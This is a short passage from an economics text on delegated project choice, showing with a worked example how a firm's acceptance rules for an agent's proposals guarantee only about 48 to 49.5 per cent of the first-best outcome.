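The agent likes C best, then A with E, then A with B, and J least of all. The first-best is 20.2. If the firm accepts C, the agent always proposes it, and the firm gets 10. If the firm refuses C, it must decide whether to accept A with E when A is good. If it accepts that pair, the agent proposes it, and the firm gets 12 even when B is good too and A with B would be worth 18. If it refuses the pair, it has no good use for A when B is worthless, and can get only J, which is worth 9 on average. Whichever rule it chooses, the firm gets at most 10, or 49.5 per cent of the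 first-best.

The firm here faces the usual choice between a reliable fallback and a rare prize, but also a pair whose value depends on B, which isn't in the proposal and which the firm can't see. Abdi and colleagues combine more such choices to construct cases in which no rule gets more than 48.1 per cent, even if it uses lotteries and takes the agent's tastes into account. The best possible guarantee for these constraints is therefore between 41.4 and 48.1 per cent.
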